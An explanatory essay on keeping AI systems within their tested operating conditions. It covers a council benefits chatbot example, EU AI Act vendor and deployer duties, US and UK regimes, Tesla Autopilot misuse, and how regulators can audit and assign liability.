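Council tax reduction is a discount on a local tax in England for people on low incomes. Each council sets its own rules for people of working age, while national rules apply to pensioners. Suppose a council wants to offer a chatbot that explains the discount. It buys access to a language model, writes a system prompt and supplies its own guidance documents. Its envelope might look like this:

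| Factor | Tested condition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explains who can apply and how, without working out amounts or advising on appeals | Topic check on each message, plus a sample of answers |
| Rules | This council's, for the current year | Ask for a postcode, and log the date |
| Applicant | Working age, and either employed or out of work | Ask before the first answer |
| Language | English | Language detector |
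| Length of conversation | Up to ten messages from the user | Counter |
| Documents | The guidance issued in April | File log |
| Model | One named version, with a fixed system prompt and settings | Configuration file |

The council has not tested the chatbot on self-employed people or students, whose income is harder to assess, so they are outside the envelope for now.

Now consider some messages that residents might send.

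| Message | Inside the envelope? | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "I work part-time and rent a flat here. How do I apply?" | Yes, if the applicant is of working age | |
| "Can you write my son's history essay?" | No, wrong task | Topic check |
| "How much will I get?" | No, wrong task | Topic check, if its description excludes amounts |
| "You turned me down. Should I appeal?" | No, wrong task | Topic check, if its description excludes appeals |
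| "My sister lives in the next town. Can she apply?" | No, another council's rules | Question about the applicant's postcode |
| "I've just turned 70. Do I still qualify?" | No, national rules apply | Question about age |
| "Do my savings count?", from a self-employed driver who hasn't mentioned his job | No, untested kind of applicant | Question about work |

Of the six messages outside the envelope, only the history essay is off topic in the ordinary sense. The other five are about council tax reduction, so a high refusal rate on exam questions would be weak evidence of how the chatbot handles those five.

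OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a ready-made check the council could use. The deployer describes the permitted topics in a sentence or two, and a language model judges each message against that description. The check flags the message if the model's confidence passes a threshold, set at 0.7 in the example. The check would work better for the council if the description named both the topic and the exclusions, such as amounts and appeals. The council would then have to test it on a few hundred real messages, because 0.7 may not be the right threshold for its residents.

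No check on the text could catch the driver's message, because an employed person might send the same words, so the chatbot has to ask for the relevant facts. A short form before the conversation, with questions about age, postcode and work, would let ordinary software check the applicant and the council against the envelope. It would also reduce the problem seen in the medical study, where people left out information because they didn't know it mattered. Anyone outside the envelope could go straight to a member of staff.

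The council could start by testing the chatbot on 300 questions for each kind of applicant, which its benefits staff would answer in advance. If the chatbot made no serious errors on a set, the rule of three would put its error rate on such questions below 1 per cent. The council should then recruit residents, give them realistic circumstances, let them question the chatbot in their own words and ask what they would do next. If many of them wrongly decided not to apply, the chatbot would be failing even if every sentence it wrote was correct.

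The results would soon go out of date. When the vendor withdraws the tested version of the model, the council has to run the questions again on the new one before switching. It also has to rewrite the answers whenever the scheme changes, which can happen every April. A reply about savings that was right in March may be wrong a month later, even though the model, the prompt and the resident's question have not changed.

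## What can regulators require, and how can they detect use outside the envelope?

Regulators can require vendors to state the conditions they tested, require deployers to stay within them, and require both to keep records that would reveal a breach. The European Union's AI Act includes duties of all three kinds, but the main ones do not apply until December 2027. US law has more gaps. Vendors of medical devices may promote only the uses the regulator has authorised, but doctors can use the devices in other ways. Police forces largely write their own rules on AI.

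### What the EU will require of vendors

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products.

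Under the amended Article 111, systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Much depends on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from its online edition of the Act, defines this as the use the vendor intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use" given in the vendor's instructions, technical documents and sales material. So if a vendor tests a hiring tool on applicants for office jobs but advertises it for every kind of job, the intended purpose includes them all. The vendor can't defend itself by pointing to a narrower description in the manual.

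Under Article 13, the vendor's instructions must also give the level of accuracy against which the vendor tested the system, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Article 15 requires vendors to declare the accuracy metrics too, so stating "98 per cent" without naming the metric would not be enough.

These duties are weaker on the details a deployer needs to check whether an input falls within the tested conditions. Vendors have to specify the input data and report results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". A vendor might give only a general warning, as many model cards do. Article 13 also doesn't expressly require a list of conditions that nobody tested, so a deployer may never learn that the test included no children.

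The Commission could fix much of this without new legislation, because Article 96 requires it to publish guidelines on applying these articles. It could use them to ask for a measurable limit, shown beside the test results, wherever accuracy varies with the input.

The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Police searching with a blurred still would be an example if the instructions ruled out such images. *Article 9* requires vendors to evaluate the risks of such misuse. Under the same article, vendors should first reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and inform and train deployers. A vendor that could make its software reject blurred photographs should therefore do so, rather than rely on the instructions to rule them out.

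However, the wording leaves some doubt about whether this ranking applies to misuse. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only use as intended, while misuse appears in point (b). Under Recital 65, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, vendors should also mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse, which supports applying the ranking to misuse. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. The recital also states that vendors need not give a system extra training specifically to address misuse. That would be a weak reason to omit an input check, because software can measure resolution or blur without retraining the main model.

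### What the EU will require of deployers

*Article 26* requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions. An inspector can easily prove a breach only if the instructions set measurable limits, such as 64 pixels between the eyes.

Deployers who control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. This duty helps when a hospital's patients differ from those in the test. It helps less with a single bad input, because one blurred photograph among thousands barely affects how representative the data is.

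Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to the instructions. The article does not expressly require deployers to report that they have ignored the instructions.

Police who use face recognition on recorded images must document each search in the case file and submit annual reports. They may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the output. But a detective could argue that a witness who picked the same face from a set of photographs supplied the additional evidence, even though the same resemblance may have led to both identifications.

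Police are also exempt from sharing sensitive operational data, meaning information on criminal cases whose disclosure could jeopardise proceedings. The same exemption appears in the Act's rules on monitoring after sale, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* reproduces. A vendor may therefore never learn what kind of images the police are submitting.

### When a deployer takes on the vendor's duties

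The Act calls the vendor the "provider". Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. It must then meet the provider's duties, including testing and documentation.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes how a company might do this by accident, under provisions that a lawyer quoted in the article calls a potential "massive time bomb". Suppose Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. Their employer might then become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

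Article 25 covers other kinds of misuse less well. Suppose a hospital takes a high-risk X-ray tool intended for adults and uses it on children. The tool was already high-risk, so the rule about changed purposes does not apply. The rule about substantial modification probably doesn't either, because Article 3 defines a modification as a change to the system, and the hospital has changed only which patients it uses the system on. On this reading, the hospital has broken the instructions but does not have to validate the new use as a provider would. ISO/IEC 17025 is stricter, requiring laboratories to validate a method again if they use it outside its scope.

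Under the 2026 amendments, when a deployer becomes a provider, the original vendor must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft Commission guidance would apply the high-risk duties to vendors of multi-purpose systems unless their documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A consistent disclaimer could therefore free a vendor from both sets of duties. An employer who ignores the disclaimer must test the system without the vendor's help.

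### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for stated indications for use. In 2018 it authorised the eye-screening system IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one model of camera. Clinic staff can check all of these conditions before they take a picture.

The vendor may not promote such a system for children without further authorisation. But US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device on their own patients for other purposes, which is known as off-label use. Under a rule the FDA amended in 2021, a vendor's knowledge of off-label use does not by itself make that use an intended one. The EU is stricter with both vendors, who must consider foreseeable misuse, and deployers, who must follow the instructions.

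The American approach has an advantage when no authorised tool exists for a patient. A doctor treating a child may reasonably prefer software tested on adults to no software. This argument is weaker for AI than for a drug with a long record of off-label use in children, because a doctor who sees only a few outputs cannot tell how often the software is wrong. The hospital should at least validate such a use on its own patients.

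Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals have narrower reporting duties. These reports will seldom reveal that software missed a nodule in a child's lung, because someone has to find the nodule later and connect the late diagnosis to the software.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged vendors to plan how they would monitor AI devices after sale, including for changes in patients or inputs. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency can ask for a monitoring plan when it reviews a device.

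### Advertising and policing in the United States

A company that advertises in the United States must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement cites evidence for a claim, such as a test result, the FTC's policy on substantiation requires the company to have at least that much evidence. For other claims, the evidence required depends on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable.

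This standard covers a vendor that advertises a test result for conditions it didn't test, as Workado did. It doesn't require a vendor to publish the conditions it tested, and a vendor that advertises no accuracy figure has little to substantiate. It also doesn't require deployers to stay within any limits, although the FTC can treat careless use as unfair to consumers, as it did with Rite Aid.

The FTC has recently become less willing to hold vendors responsible for what customers might do with their tools. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Four months earlier, it had finalised its order against Workado, which, unlike Rytr, had made a false accuracy claim itself. On that evidence, the FTC seems more likely to pursue false accuracy claims than foreseeable misuse.

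Police use has even less federal regulation. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) recommended best practices for law enforcement agencies, including limits on use and safeguards before and after deployment. The department wrote it to comply with an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The recommendations were never binding, and police forces can still choose to follow them.

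The report also drew on a White House memorandum that required federal agencies to test AI in real-world contexts and monitor it. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 but kept requirements that agencies test "high-impact" AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards. These requirements don't apply to city police departments.

Lawsuits can produce some of the missing rules. In its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a lineup identification that directly followed one. It also agreed to an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. These rules apply only in Detroit and came after a wrongful arrest.

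### The UK forensic code

The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code has applied in England and Wales since October 2023. Before a forensic unit covered by the code uses a method in casework, it must define what the method's users need, test whether the method meets those needs, and record the result. The unit must therefore validate the method for a stated use and can't rely only on the developer's general accuracy figure.

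The regulator can investigate and order a unit to stop work that creates a substantial risk to an investigation or a trial. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but a court may take a breach into account. The code's main weakness for AI is that it covers defined forensic activities, but not every program that helps police choose a suspect.

| Regime | Must the vendor state tested conditions? | Must the deployer stay inside them? | How might a breach come to light? |
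|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but input limits only "when appropriate" | Yes, as far as the instructions state them | Logs, incident reports, inspections |
| US medical devices | Yes, through indications and labelling | No, doctors may go beyond them | Injury reports, inspections of vendors |
| US advertising law | No, but its claims need evidence | No general duty | Complaints, comparison with test results |
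| US city police | No general federal duty | Depends on local law and policy | Court disclosure, local audits |
| Forensic code, England and Wales | The forensic unit must validate its own stated use | Yes, for activities the code covers | Accreditation visits, investigations, court disclosure |

### Tesla: a warning in the manual or a technical limit?

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was for highways with limited access, where traffic does not normally cross, but the driver could still switch it on on this road.

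The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue binding rules, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another driver died in a very similar crash in Florida. Tesla told the board that such limits do not apply to a driver-assistance system because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

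This argument is partly right, because the driver can see roadworks or ice that the car may not detect, and remains legally responsible for driving. But a car with satellite positioning and a map can usually determine whether it is on a limited-access highway. General Motors had already built Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped roads.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. A software update made alerts more prominent, added extra checks when drivers used the steering function away from limited-access highways, and suspended use of the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not block the function on other roads.

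When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do. It also opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, because cars had crashed after being updated and drivers could reverse part of the remedy.

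A map-based limit would have prevented only some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, because many involved inattentive drivers and not all happened on roads the system wasn't designed for. Ford's BlueCruise offers hands-free driving only on approved highways, yet it was active in two fatal crashes in early 2024. A technical limit keeps a system inside its design domain, but someone still has to show that the system works well there.

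### How could a regulator find out?

The most direct way to detect use outside the operating envelope is to keep the system's inputs and compare them with the envelope. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches, the minimum log contains the time of use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the threshold, the software version or searches that found nobody.

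Keeping only the inputs that led to a match could mislead an auditor. If poor stills are less likely to produce a match, the records kept would understate the share of police searches that used them.

| | All searches | Searches with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Good images | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Poor stills | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share that are poor stills | 10% | 3.6% |

The auditor would calculate a share of poor stills about a third of the true one and would have no record of the 700 that failed. If officers had edited a photograph before submitting it, the log might hold only the edited version. Regulators should therefore ask for every input, the original file and the settings. For face searches this means keeping more pictures of people who may be innocent, so only auditors should have access and the data should have a deletion date. Keeping records for six months may not be enough, because a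 court case that reveals the right answer can take longer.

Auditors can check a random sample of inputs instead of every record. If 2 per cent of inputs break a limit, a random sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. The deployer must not choose the sample, and the limit must be one the auditor can measure. An audit of inputs will miss a change of task, so the auditor also has to read internal guidance and ask staff how they use the outputs. Similarly, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events miss failures in how people delegate to AI and oversee it.

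A regulator can also submit unsuitable inputs without notice and see whether the system or its staff reject them. If a check wrongly accepts 10 per cent of such inputs, submitting 30 gives a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure. The tests need to be secret because a vendor that knows about a test could handle it differently from ordinary use. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, using software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

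EU product law already lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, obtain samples under a cover identity. Secret tests can show which inputs a system would accept, but not how often people send them. They can also do harm if staff act on the results. A test of a police face search should use photographs of volunteers, and a supervisor should know about it so that officers do not pursue a false lead.

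Incident reports cost less but miss far more. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights, so a hospital that used an untested setting for a year without noticing any harm would have nothing to report. Even severe harm can go unrecorded. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which a device such as an airbag had deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. A regulator should use incident reports to decide where to investigate, not to estimate how often misuse happens.

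Comparing sales material with test reports is the cheapest method, and it can work before anyone is hurt. A regulator could list each advertised use and look for a test that covers it. The comparison won't reveal a deployer that ignores accurate instructions, and outsiders can't make it if the vendor keeps its tests private. Under *Article 74*, authorities can obtain the documents they need. They can also demand source code, but only if it is necessary and other checks have failed or proved insufficient, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Test results and input logs would usually be more useful than the code for detecting use outside the envelope.

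The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems, mainly those whose vendor also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Under the new Article 75a, the office can inspect premises, order access to a system and require a company to retain data. Systems provided by police or border authorities are among the exceptions.

### Who should answer for misuse?

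The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an AI system causes harm outside its tested conditions, who that is depends on which limit the user broke and who could detect the breach.

| Misuse | Who could prevent it most easily? |
|---|---|
| A blurred photograph enters a face search | The vendor, with a check in the software |
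| A hospital runs children's scans through an adult tool | The vendor if the file gives the patient's age, otherwise the hospital |
| Police lower the match threshold | The police, unless the vendor advertised the lower setting |
| An employer treats predicted length of stay as diligence | The employer |
| Staff disable or deceive an input check | The deployer |

If vendors had all the responsibility, deployers would have less reason to be careful, and vendors might block every unusual input to protect themselves, leaving more people without an answer. A strict age limit on an X-ray tool could stop a children's hospital from testing whether the tool works for its patients. Vendors could avoid this by letting a qualified person override the limit and recording the reason.

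Deployers should not bear all the responsibility for enforcing limits that software can check. The vendor can write a blur check once, while thousands of users would have to judge every photograph correctly, often in a hurry. The vendor also knows more about the tests. A warning in the manual against using blurred images should not protect a vendor that knows users submit them and could easily make the software reject them.

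Many systems involve more than two companies. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that AI supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the EU Act. In the earlier example of a council's benefits chatbot, one company might supply the language model, another the chat software, and the council its own guidance. Their contracts should state who tests each new version and who tells the others about a failure, because otherwise each may assume another has done it.

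A regulator can act against both the vendor and the deployer if the vendor omitted an obvious check and the deployer ignored a clear instruction. If the deployer did not save the input or the settings, the regulator should not assume that they were inside the envelope. The deployer relied on the accuracy figure, so it should have to show that the figure applied, as PCAST expects of a forensic examiner who quotes an error rate.
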